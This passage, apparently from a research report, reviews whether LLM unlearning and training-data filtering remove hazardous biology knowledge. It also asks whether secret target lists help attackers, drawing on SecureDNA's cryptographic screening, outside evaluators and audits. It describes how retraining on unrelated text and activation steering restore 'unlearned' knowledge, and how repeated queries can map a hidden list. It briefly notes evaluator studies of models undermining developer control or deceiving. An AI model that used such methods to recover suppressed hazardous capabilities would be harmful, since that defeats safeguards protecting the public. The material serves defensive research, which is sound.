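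Such controls are rare. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), who created the BLUR unlearning tests, describe the "gold standard" as comparison with a model trained from scratch without the material. They add that this is usually impractical because training is expensive and researchers often lack access to the original data.

Deeb and Roger tested models only on facts that nobody can guess from the facts used in retraining. Knowing the year of one twentieth-century event, for example, does not reveal the year of another, so the retraining could not have taught the models the answers.

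Their figure of at least 88% comes from a different formula, which divides the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. If the original croissant model stayed at 60%, this ratio would be 55/60, or 92%, instead of 84%. On questions with four options, a model without the knowledge would score about 25/60, or 42%, by guessing. Percentages from different studies are therefore not directly comparable.

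Slow recovery is harder to interpret than fast recovery because, as Deeb and Roger point out, some methods aim specifically to make further training slower or more difficult. A model treated this way might take a long time to start answering correctly again even if it had never lost the knowledge.

### The experiments of 2024

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested the public version of Zephyr-7B from which Li and colleagues had removed hazardous knowledge with RMU. The original model answered 64.4% of WMDP's biology questions correctly, and the unlearned model answered 29.9%. After a very small amount of training on text that did not cover the removed material, the unlearned model scored 61.6%. By the formula above, it recovered 92% of what it had lost.

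In the same test, a copy of the model trained only to refuse questions about the subject recovered 80% of its lost score, and a copy treated with NPO, a general-purpose unlearning method, recovered 66%. RMU, the only one of the three methods designed for hazardous knowledge, was therefore the easiest to reverse in this test.

They also altered the model's activations as it ran, without changing its parameters. The RMU model then scored 64.7%, slightly more than the original model. This is stronger evidence than retraining that the knowledge remained, because the model received no new training. Łucki and colleagues conclude that current unlearning methods "largely obfuscate hazardous knowledge instead of erasing it".

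This mostly settles the dispute about whether RMU removes knowledge or hides it. Li and colleagues relied on simple classifiers that read the model's activations, but Deeb and Roger explain that these can miss information that is still in the parameters. Łucki and colleagues likewise found that RMU hides knowledge from such classifiers better than refusal training does, even though retraining easily reverses RMU.

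Deeb and Roger reached a similar conclusion about RMU and two other methods, counting only cases in which unlearning reduced the model's accuracy on the knowledge it was meant to keep by no more than 5%. They also taught models invented birthdays in an extra round of training and then used unlearning to remove them. Unlearning seemed to last better for these birthdays than for facts from the models' original training. Models learn hazardous knowledge in their original training, so tests that use invented facts may make unlearning look more durable than it is for that knowledge.

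*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Shengyuan Hu and other researchers made a model unlearn a passage from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*. They then trained it on general descriptions of the characters that did not include the passage, and the model reproduced the passage. Researchers call this "benign relearning" because the new training text is harmless and does not contain what the model recovers.

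### What kind of text brings knowledge back

BLUR provides some evidence that related text restores removed knowledge much better than unrelated text. If so, an attacker would benefit from knowing which topics the developer had removed. Hu and colleagues retrained unlearned models on text of high, medium or low relevance to the removed subject. The low-relevance text was "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless Latin filler. They then measured how closely the wording of each model's answers matched that of the original model's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

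One model that had unlearned the WMDP material scored 0.12 before retraining. Its score rose to 0.31 after retraining on the most relevant text, 0.17 after general college biology and 0.15 after filler. On a benchmark about famous people, retraining on filler lowered the score for all three unlearning methods that Hu and colleagues tested this way, which contradicts their statement that retraining helped in every case, even with text of little relevance.

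Yoon and colleagues dispute how much the relevance of the retraining text matters. BLUR's collections of text differed in size, so the larger ones gave the model more training. Recovery also rises and falls during training, so a single measurement can miss the peak. When Yoon and colleagues used the same amount of training for every collection and recorded the best score for each, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, filler text worked about as well as descriptions of Harry.

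When further training brings back removed knowledge, the form of the training sentences may matter more than their topic. One experiment used a public set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. A model was made to unlearn ten of the authors, then trained further to see whether it would recover their full names. Training on other facts about the same ten people restored fewer names than training on questions that asked for the full names of different people. In one comparison, the facts about the same people had no effect, while the similarly worded questions restored names quickly.

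To measure how alike two sentences are in form, Yoon and colleagues count the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other:

similarity = 1 − (number of changes / length of the longer sentence)

"Plain scone" and "plain stone" differ by one character out of 11, so their similarity is 1 − 1/11, or 0.91. The questions about different people averaged 0.45 in similarity to the target questions, compared with 0.23 for the other facts about the same people.

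One explanation is that the model had learned to avoid a type of answer instead of forgetting the particular names. Yoon and colleagues used their finding to improve unlearning by rewriting the forget set in a variety of sentence forms before unlearning. The model then forgot faster, relearned less and kept more of its other abilities.

Most of this evidence concerns invented authors that the model learned about only in an extra round of training, the condition that Deeb and Roger warn about. Yoon and colleagues repeated BLUR's comparison on WMDP, but their controlled test of sentence form used the invented authors, so it is uncertain how much sentence form explains the return of hazardous knowledge. The disagreement also matters less for target lists than it might seem, because Łucki and colleagues reversed RMU with text that did not cover the removed material.

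### Attempts to make unlearning last

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer a mathematical explanation of why unlearned knowledge returns so quickly. As a model reads different texts, its activations vary a great deal along a few directions and only slightly along many others. The researchers found that unlearning mostly changes the activations along the highly variable directions, and that retraining often reverses more than 90% of those changes. Their theory gives the share of the change that retraining reverses along any one direction as roughly

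1 − exp(−*cσ*²*T*)

where *σ*² is how much the activations vary along that direction, *T* is the amount of retraining, and *c* is a constant. If *cσ*²*T* is 3, retraining reverses 95% of the change. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variation, the same retraining reverses only 3%.

They therefore designed Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which concentrates the changes in the less variable directions. They tested it with Deeb and Roger's method, which retrains a model on some facts and tests it on others. They added MCU to RMU and to a combination of two newer techniques, MLP Breaking and CIR. CIR also avoids the highly variable directions, but at a different point in the calculation. The original model scored 64.0% on their biology questions and 57.6% on their cybersecurity questions. The shares in this table are calculated from their published scores.

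| Method | Biology score after unlearning | Biology score after retraining | Share recovered, biology | Share recovered, cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% | 62% | 90% |
| RMU with MCU | 28.0% | 48.7% | 58% | 87% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 18% | 45% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% | 9% | 18% |

MCU improved RMU only slightly by itself, but greatly when combined with CIR. With all three techniques, the biology score after retraining was barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and the model's general knowledge score fell only from 65.1% to 64.5%. Unlearning can evidently last much longer than it did in the 2024 experiments.

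How much longer is uncertain, because the researchers did only a limited amount of retraining. According to their formula, 100 times as much would reverse 95% of the change along the less variable direction too. But they also argue that the training signals along these directions tend to cancel out, so an attacker might never restore the directions reliably. They did not test whether the models resist specially worded prompts, which can sometimes bring out suppressed knowledge without retraining.

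Low recovery can also have causes other than successful removal. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) retrained 11 versions of the same model, each produced by a different unlearning method. Six of them gained almost nothing. Three of the six had barely changed during unlearning, so they had lost nothing that they could regain. The other three had collapsed and did badly even on subjects unrelated to the removed material.

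The other five versions had changed without collapsing, and they regained between 6 and 30 percentage points. The RMU version regained 27. None of the 11 versions combined substantial forgetting, general ability and strong resistance to retraining.

TRIAGE, the framework that Ataee and Triantafillou used, measures how unlearning changes a model's sensitivity to three kinds of text: the material to be removed, closely related material, and unrelated material. A large change on all three can mean the model has collapsed. Among the 11 versions, those that changed more on the removed material tended to recover more of it (rank correlation 0.65). The researchers do not treat a large change as proof that the knowledge is gone.

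By this standard, the best results from Xiao and colleagues do not look like a general collapse, since the model kept nearly all of its general knowledge. But a general knowledge test covers dozens of subjects, so a serious loss in one or two would barely affect the average. In the TRIAGE tests, RMU cut accuracy by 48% on the removed material and by 28% on neighbouring subjects, such as college biology and computer security. A separate score for ordinary biology would help show whether MCU avoids this kind of damage.

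Results for one model may not apply to another. Ataee and Triantafillou ran their relearning test on a single model. RMU had a clear effect on that model but left a larger one, Qwen3-32B, almost unchanged. They also used a fixed amount of retraining, so a longer test might give a different ranking.

### Models trained without the material

O'Brien and colleagues ran the largest public test of filtering hazardous material out of training data so that a model never learns it. Their filtered and unfiltered models each had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on about 550 billion tokens of text. The filtered models did no better than chance on a version of the WMDP biology test that does not show the answer choices.

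O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the models on the scientific papers in WMDP's biology forget set, for up to 10,000 parameter updates and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning throughout. O'Brien and colleagues report that earlier safeguards consistently failed within several hundred updates, and that filtering lasted more than ten times as long as the best of them.

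Further training on harmless text from Wikipedia did not improve the filtered models' scores on the removed subject, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's activations when it processes hazardous material. We would expect this if circuit breaking suppresses knowledge and filtering prevents the model from acquiring it.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and that 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the text in the models' original training. They stopped the original training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the standard biology test, so even that model was weak. They did not train any of the models to hold conversations, and they built all their tests of the removed knowledge from multiple-choice questions. A more skilful attacker might recover more than they did.

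To test whether the filtered models could use information they were given, the researchers had a language model write 1,000 new multiple-choice questions from summaries of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant summary, the filtered models answered well, much as the unfiltered model did. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

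The researchers also tried training models on deliberately incorrect biology. This brought no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The documents could not have taught the models correct biology, so the researchers suspect that they made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better. A higher score after further training therefore doesn't always mean that a model has learned or recovered the missing knowledge.

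Another experiment found a much smaller advantage for filtering whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, by Neil Rathi and Alec Radford, used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and measured how much further training on medical text each model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one. At the largest size tested, 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained on filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as much as a model that had unlearned medicine through RMU. A model trained on data with individual medical tokens removed needed 13 times as much as the RMU model.

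Before retraining, the RMU model seemed to have much less medical knowledge than the filtered models. It improved steeply almost as soon as retraining began, while the filtered models improved gradually. A developer who tested the models only before retraining would have misjudged which safeguard was stronger.

Filtering whole documents may work less well because it misses short passages in documents that are mostly about something else. Rathi and Radford mention that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English text. A model trained on filtered documents may therefore still have learned a little of the subject. The 1.5-fold advantage doesn't necessarily contradict the much larger one that O'Brien and colleagues found, because the two teams studied different subjects, compared filtering with different safeguards and measured recovery differently.

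Rathi and Radford also found that larger models needed less retraining to recover the knowledge, as a share of their original training compute, whichever method had removed it. This share fell most steeply with size for RMU, so filtering's advantage over RMU grew. Their largest model is still far smaller than current commercial models, so it is uncertain whether the trend continues at that scale.

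### Anthropic's experience with filtering

The filter that Chen and colleagues built at Anthropic had a more modest effect. It lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, which cut the margin above chance by 33%. Each score has a margin of error of 0.4 points, so the true cut could be between about a quarter and two fifths. The unfiltered model was not far above chance, which left little room for a larger drop.

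The choice of filter mattered considerably. Chen and colleagues added a second classifier, which had been the most accurate on their synthetic test documents, but the combined filter slightly raised the harmful score. They think the synthetic documents may have been too unlike real training data. They did not test whether their filtered models would resist retraining, and they list this as a question for future work.

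An Anthropic employee who works on safeguards against misuse later reported less favourable results from filtering. Removing only very specific information about chemical and biological weapons had a fairly small effect on the company's models' abilities in those areas. Broader filtering had mixed results, and effective filtering would probably have removed so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists. The employee also expected filtering to matter less as models get better at looking things up. Anthropic concluded that classifiers that screen conversations were a better choice.

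This account came without scores, model sizes or a description of the tests, so it is weaker evidence than a published experiment. But it is compatible with what O'Brien and colleagues found, because their blocklist was deliberately broad and their models were small. A narrow filter may well achieve less with a more capable model, which could work out some of the missing details from the science the filter left in.

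If narrow filtering has little effect, a precise list of what the developer tried to remove would be a poor guide to what the model does not know. The model would still have much of the ability that worried the developer.

### Whether a target list would help an attacker

Most existing kinds of unlearning leave the knowledge in the model, and further training on text about other subjects can be enough to bring it back. A list of what was removed might help an attacker decide what to ask afterwards, but it would contribute little to the recovery.

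If hazardous knowledge was filtered out of the training data, an attacker has to teach the model something new. O'Brien and colleagues believe that good training data will be harder to get than computing power, since anyone able to retrain a model for 100 steps probably has the equipment and skill to continue for thousands more at little extra cost. Li and colleagues reported spending over $200,000 on the WMDP datasets and tests, and O'Brien and colleagues infer that a high-quality collection could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require extensive expert help. Truly hazardous material might be harder still to assemble, since WMDP contains only proxy knowledge.

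The $200,000 is weak support for this estimate because it covers the expert-written test questions as well as the texts. The biology texts were existing papers, so collecting them may have cost far less. Tens of thousands of dollars would also deter an individual much more than a government or a well-funded group.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge a larger gap in the argument, which is that nobody understands very well how the effort put into a hazardous dataset affects what a model learns from it. A small, carefully chosen dataset might work better than a large one, or it might be too small to teach the model much. They tested only one dataset of proxy material, so they cannot tell which is true.

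An attacker who has gathered the right documents can also read them or put them in a prompt. Retraining might still save time by letting the model combine information from thousands of papers, but much of the difficult work would already be done. If data is the main obstacle, the attacker's hardest task is finding and choosing the documents, and a target list could help with that.

How much the list would help an attacker depends on what is on it. With only the names of topics, an attacker would know where to search but would still have to collect and sort the material. A list of documents would save much of that work, particularly if the documents are public. O'Brien and colleagues seem to have made a similar distinction, because they released their models and filtering code but withheld the documents the filter had removed, out of "an abundance of caution".

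Their retraining experiment also provides the best available evidence that even a very detailed target list does not lead to quick recovery when the knowledge is absent, although they did not design it to test this. They retrained the filtered models on the same papers they had used to build the blocklist, which simulated an attacker who had the full text of every paper that defined the target. The models still resisted for 10,000 steps.

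It doesn't show how much the list helped, because there was no comparison with an attacker who had to find suitable papers without it. Researchers could make that comparison safely with a harmless subject. They could train a model on data without any pastry recipes, then ask two teams to teach it pastry on the same budget, giving only one team the list of removed recipes. The difference between their results would directly measure the list's value, but no such experiment appears to have been published.

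## Whether a target list can stay secret while others check the safeguard

Nobody has measured how much a target list would help an attacker, so developers must judge for themselves what to publish. Li et al., O'Brien et al. and Chen et al. made different choices.

### What three teams published and what they kept back

| Team | Published | Kept back | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Proxy questions, code and unlearned models, plus a biology forget set for people who register | The most hazardous questions and the blocklist | Sensitive questions could help attackers, and US law controls their export |
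| O'Brien and colleagues | 18 models, the filtering code and a random sample of 100 blocklist terms | The documents the filter removed | Caution |
| Chen and colleagues | A description of six types of classifier, with test scores | The list of named entities | None |

Li and colleagues tried to pick areas of biology for WMDP that would show developers what models should not pass on, but would add little risk if made public. They say a public benchmark cannot list every dual-use area, and they consulted outside biosecurity experts about which to include. Their stated reasons for secrecy concern the questions, but similar worries may explain why they did not share the blocklist.

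Anyone can use the public questions to test a model on the topics the team chose. It is harder to check whether those questions are a good substitute for the more dangerous private ones. Li and colleagues report that when they used an early method called CUT to make a model unlearn the public material, the model also lost its knowledge of the private questions. Using proxy knowledge depends on results like this, but outsiders cannot repeat the test without the private questions. Outsiders could test RMU, the method in the later version of the paper, because the unlearned model was public, and they found that RMU mostly hid knowledge instead of removing it.

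The team used its keyword blocklist to keep sensitive topics out of a second collection, which contains 66,360 general biology papers. O'Brien and colleagues note that the team has not shared the list or a record of which paper each question came from. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which ordinary papers the keywords excluded by mistake, and they cannot easily tell whether a filtered model fails a question because the filter removed the question's source paper.

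O'Brien and colleagues could be more open because they worked only with proxies. In a blog post about the project, they explain that the knowledge they filtered out is "not unsafe in itself", and they invite others to try to break their models. The filtered and unfiltered models differ only in their training data, so anyone can compare them to measure how the filter affected a model's abilities. But outsiders cannot count the filter's mistakes for themselves without the removed documents. They can estimate from the published figures that about nine in ten of the web pages the blocklist flagged were off target, but they cannot work out which subjects lost the most.

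Outsiders can check least about Anthropic's filter. Chen and colleagues rated their classifiers with a score called F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A croissant filter with 67% precision and 80% recall has an F1 of 0.73. Anthropic's best classifier scored 0.96 on synthetic documents, and a smaller one scored 0.94. But adding the higher-scoring classifier to the filter made the results worse, so a good score on a private test does not guarantee a good filter. The researchers also read some of the training documents the filter had flagged and found that these matched the content they meant to remove. This is evidence of the filter's precision but not its recall, because finding what it missed would have required reading unflagged documents.

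Anthropic calculated no F1 score for the list of named entities, which it had designed to catch only some kinds of harm. Adding the list brought no consistent benefit, so outsiders may not lose much by not seeing it, but they have to trust Anthropic's report of that result.

Companies also have reasons for secrecy unrelated to weapons. O'Brien and colleagues mention competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits, either of which could lead a company to say little about its training data. An outsider who knows only that a list is secret cannot tell which reason applies.

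### How SecureDNA screens orders against a list it does not show

All three teams had to choose between showing people something and keeping it from them. SecureDNA instead lets a company check orders against a list it cannot read. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* describes the steps.

1. The DNA company converts a piece of the customer's order into a number by hashing it, then disguises the number using a random secret.
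2. It sends the disguised number to several servers, called keyservers. Each holds one share of a secret key, applies its share to the number and returns the result.
3. The company combines the results and removes the disguise. This gives it a "keyed hash" of the piece of DNA.
4. It sends the keyed hash to a database that stores the hazards in the same form, and the database returns whether there is a match.

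In symbols, the keyed hash of a sequence *s* is

*f*ₖ(*s*) = *M*(*s*)ᵏ

where *M* is an ordinary hash function and *k* is the secret key.

As a small example, suppose the hash of a pastry's name is 2 and the key is 5, split into shares of 2 and 3. The company disguises the hash by squaring it and sends 4 to both keyservers. One returns 4², or 16, and the other returns 4³, or 64. The company multiplies these to get 1,024, then takes the square root to undo the squaring. The result is 32, which is 2⁵, the hash raised to the power of the key. Neither server received the hash itself, and nobody had to put the whole key together.

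Anyone could work out the key with numbers this small, so SecureDNA uses a kind of arithmetic in which that is not feasible. It also splits the key among keyservers using Shamir secret sharing, so that a set number of them can do the calculation together but any smaller group learns nothing about the key.

Each party learns only part of what is going on:

- **The customer** learns whether the company will make the DNA.
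- **The DNA company** knows the order and learns whether it matches a hazard, but cannot read the rest of the list.
- **The keyservers** see disguised numbers, and how many of them each company sends.
- **The database** receives keyed hashes and finds the matches, but its operator cannot turn the hashes back into DNA.
- **The curator,** who compiles the list of hazards, knows what is on it.

Nobody can test guesses in private, which ordinary hashes would allow. Even someone who stole the hashed database would need the keyservers' help with every guess, and the keyservers can count the requests.

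### Why the system still needs limits on queries

Cryptography cannot hide from the DNA company whether an order matches the list, because the company has to know whether to fill it. Each order therefore tests one guess about the list. Suppose a bakery checks orders against a secret list of 50 pastries, and a customer has a cookbook index with 5,000 names. With unlimited questions, the customer could identify every listed pastry in the index in an afternoon. With a limit of 100 questions a day, this would take 50 days, which would give the bakery time to notice that someone was going through pastries in alphabetical order.

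SecureDNA's keyservers and database each count how many sequences a company has submitted in the previous 24 hours. The SecureDNA team also watches for unusual activity and can withdraw a company's access. In addition, it periodically changes which variants of the hazards are in the database, so some of what an outsider has learned goes out of date. (This does not protect the original entries, which stay the same.)

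In 2025, six researchers, one of them also at the US National Security Agency, published the *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*. The main flaw they found was in how SecureDNA's servers and the DNA companies identified themselves to each other: the companies could confirm that they had reached the right servers, but the servers could not be sure which company was contacting them. This flaw could have undermined the limits, which apply to each company separately, if an attacker had also gained control of a server. The researchers did not break the cryptography.

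The researchers judged the risk to be low because an attacker would need a compromised server, SecureDNA's monitoring would eventually detect the extra queries, and the stolen entries would have limited value. Still, an attacker could probably have learned some of the list. SecureDNA adopted the researchers' corrected procedure in version 1.1.0 of its software.

When the researchers presented their findings, the SecureDNA team replied that keeping the database secret was not very important, because public documents already describe most known hazards, and that it was more concerned about the relatively few new hazards that are not yet widely known. The project's earlier documentation had called for protecting the database's secrecy "at the highest possible level". The researchers still consider secrecy an important goal, but they point out that a much simpler system would be enough if the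 database did not have to be secret. A simpler system would also have had fewer places where a flaw like this one could go unnoticed.

This is good evidence that outsiders can check much of a safeguard without seeing its list. The researchers relied on about 64,000 lines of public code because the written descriptions were not detailed enough. But SecureDNA's main defence against people guessing the list is monitoring, which uses software that is not public and that the project's white paper does not mention. The researchers had to accept SecureDNA's description of it. They also did not review the biology, so their analysis cannot show whether the database contains the right hazards.

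Version 1.1.0 has an optional feature that lets the database return a signed record of its answer, which a DNA company can keep as proof that it screened an order. This could help with a different kind of check, but the researchers had not studied the feature when they published.

### What carries over to AI classifiers

An AI developer could adopt several of SecureDNA's practices without any unusual mathematics. It could publish its filtering code but not its list, limit how many queries each user can make, watch for people who seem to be mapping the safeguard, and keep signed records of its checks.

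The cryptography is harder to reuse because it finds exact matches. "Croissant" and "that curved French pastry with all the butter" have completely different hashes, so a list containing the first would not match a question that used the second. SecureDNA handles a similar problem by adding variants of each hazard to its database, but people can describe a topic in far too many ways to list. A learned classifier handles new wording better, but it has no separate entries to hash.

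A company that runs its own classifier also has little use for SecureDNA's design, since it already has both its list and the user's request. The design would be more useful if the list belonged to someone else. An agency such as the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which gave Anthropic only indicators it was allowed to share, could in principle let a company check for particular terms without handing them over. The company would still learn each term that produced a match.

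That weakness would be much more serious for training data than for conversations. O'Brien and colleagues had to check about 410 million documents, which would take more than a year at a million queries a day. Even that query limit would be far too high to protect a list of a few thousand terms. The company would also end up with a large collection of flagged documents, from which it could infer much of the list.

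Limits are easier to enforce on DNA companies than on the public. SecureDNA identifies companies by certificates that it can revoke, while a chatbot may have many millions of users, some with several accounts. If people can download a classifier, its developer cannot enforce any limit.

### Outside evaluators with inside access

Another way to check a secret list is to show it to a few outsiders who agree not to disclose it. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both began giving outside evaluators more access to their internal work.

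In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it cannot publish everything about its safety work because some information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, a reason that could apply equally well to target lists. It therefore lets evaluators study the information and publish reasoned conclusions about the risks. The company began with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, and is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture.

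EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices, with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove information in certain sensitive categories, and it decides what falls into them.

Anthropic used this power on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of important evidence that were missing, although some were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. METR also warned that much of the removed evidence had more than one plausible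 interpretation, and readers cannot weigh the interpretations for themselves.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under terms that let Anthropic veto it or cut any part of it, but in that case Anthropic cut nothing. The reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report, so they probably had much less to give away. Evaluators with deeper access can reach better-informed conclusions, but they may be able to publish a smaller share of their reasons.

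This problem would be acute in an audit of a target list, because the evidence is the secret entries themselves. Auditors could say the list was sensible, but they could hardly quote from it to show why.

OpenAI chose four evaluators for its pilot: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the arrangements include a secure place to work on site, rules about conflicts of interest and a process for settling disputes. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms in more detail in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Evaluators may see partly trained models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what they are assessing. OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but cannot ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo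 Research cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or the evaluators can establish it independently.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise but welcomes the choice of evaluators and the questions they will study.

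None of these arrangements appears to cover target lists. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concerns whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. METR will look for misbehaviour in a large training run at OpenAI and plans to test the company's monitoring, while Goodfire will study what happens inside the models. SecureBio seems the best qualified of these organisations to judge a list of hazardous biology, but no public account appears to describe it doing so for Anthropic.

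Some evaluators can already see training data, so showing them target lists might not require a completely new kind of access. A company would have to add the lists to the evaluators' work and find people who know enough biology or chemistry to assess them.

### Official bodies and required audits

Government bodies have helped design such safeguards. Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute worked with O'Brien and colleagues on their filter, and the National Nuclear Security Administration helped Anthropic with its nuclear classifier. Neither project was an audit of a company's own list, and there appears to be no public record of such an audit by a government body.

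A government body might have some advantages as an auditor. Its staff can hold security clearances, so they could compare a company's list with classified assessments that most private evaluators cannot read. They could also compare several companies' lists and tell each company what it had missed, without showing it a competitor's list. However, a government might want entries added for political reasons, which is what critics of hidden lists worry about. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments could support outside evaluators, including how to fund them and keep them independent.

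An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large developers of advanced AI to undergo independent audits every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. However, a general duty to undergo an audit does not guarantee that the auditor will read a target list.

### What an auditor could report about a secret list

An auditor who had read a list could publish useful figures without revealing any entries. Suppose a baker removes 10,000 recipes from a collection to get rid of croissants, and an auditor reads 300 of them, chosen at random. If all 300 are croissant recipes, the auditor can report with about 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the removals were mistakes, without publishing any of the recipes. When a random sample of *n* items contains no errors, the upper limit on the error rate at that confidence level is roughly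 3/*n*.

Omissions are harder to find because reading the list does not reveal them. The auditor could ask a second baker, who has not seen the list, to name 100 pastries that belong on it. If the list contains 80 of them, it covers about 80% of what this baker would include. True coverage could well be lower, since two bakers with the same training may forget the same pastries.

An audit also covers a list only as it was on a certain day. To make later changes detectable, the developer could combine the whole list with a long random number and publish a single hash of the result. Outsiders could not test guesses against the hash without knowing the random number. If the developer added or removed an entry, the next auditor would find that the list no longer matched the published hash. This could deter a developer from quietly adding entries for other purposes, such as political censorship.

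Even these figures would give attackers some information. From a published recall of 80%, they could infer that a fifth of the target material got through, though not which fifth. An auditor also cannot settle whether a branch of biology with both medical and military uses belongs on the list. Experts can reasonably disagree about that, and a secret audit leaves the decision to the few people allowed to take part.

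### Weighing secrecy against its costs

The drawbacks of secrecy are easier to document than the benefits. Users of Stable Diffusion and Copilot had to guess what the products would block because the lists were hidden. Secrecy also hinders research. Li and colleagues created WMDP partly because companies kept their own tests private, which limited what anyone else could learn about reducing the risk. O'Brien and colleagues complain that companies give too few details about their filtering for others to draw scientific conclusions.

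The benefits of secrecy are hard to measure because nobody can count the attacks it prevented. Still, if a leaked entry could help someone cause a pandemic, avoiding even a low chance of that might justify considerable inconvenience to researchers. But this argument depends on the entry being both dangerous and hard to find, and the SecureDNA team itself thinks that is true of only a small part of its database.

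The decisions about WMDP suggest that researchers can treat different parts of a list differently. O'Brien and colleagues did their work using only the public questions and the papers available on registration, so registration does not seem to have been much of an obstacle, at least for an established research team.

An AI developer could divide its target list along similar lines. It could publish the broad headings and any entries already on official lists, share more specialised entries with approved researchers, and reserve those that depend on unpublished expert judgement for auditors. Publishing even the familiar entries would carry some risk, if Esvelt is right that collecting public hazards in one place makes them easier to misuse. Sorting the entries would also take skilled people, who might sometimes put one in the wrong group. But the secret part could then be short enough for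 auditors to read every entry instead of a sample.
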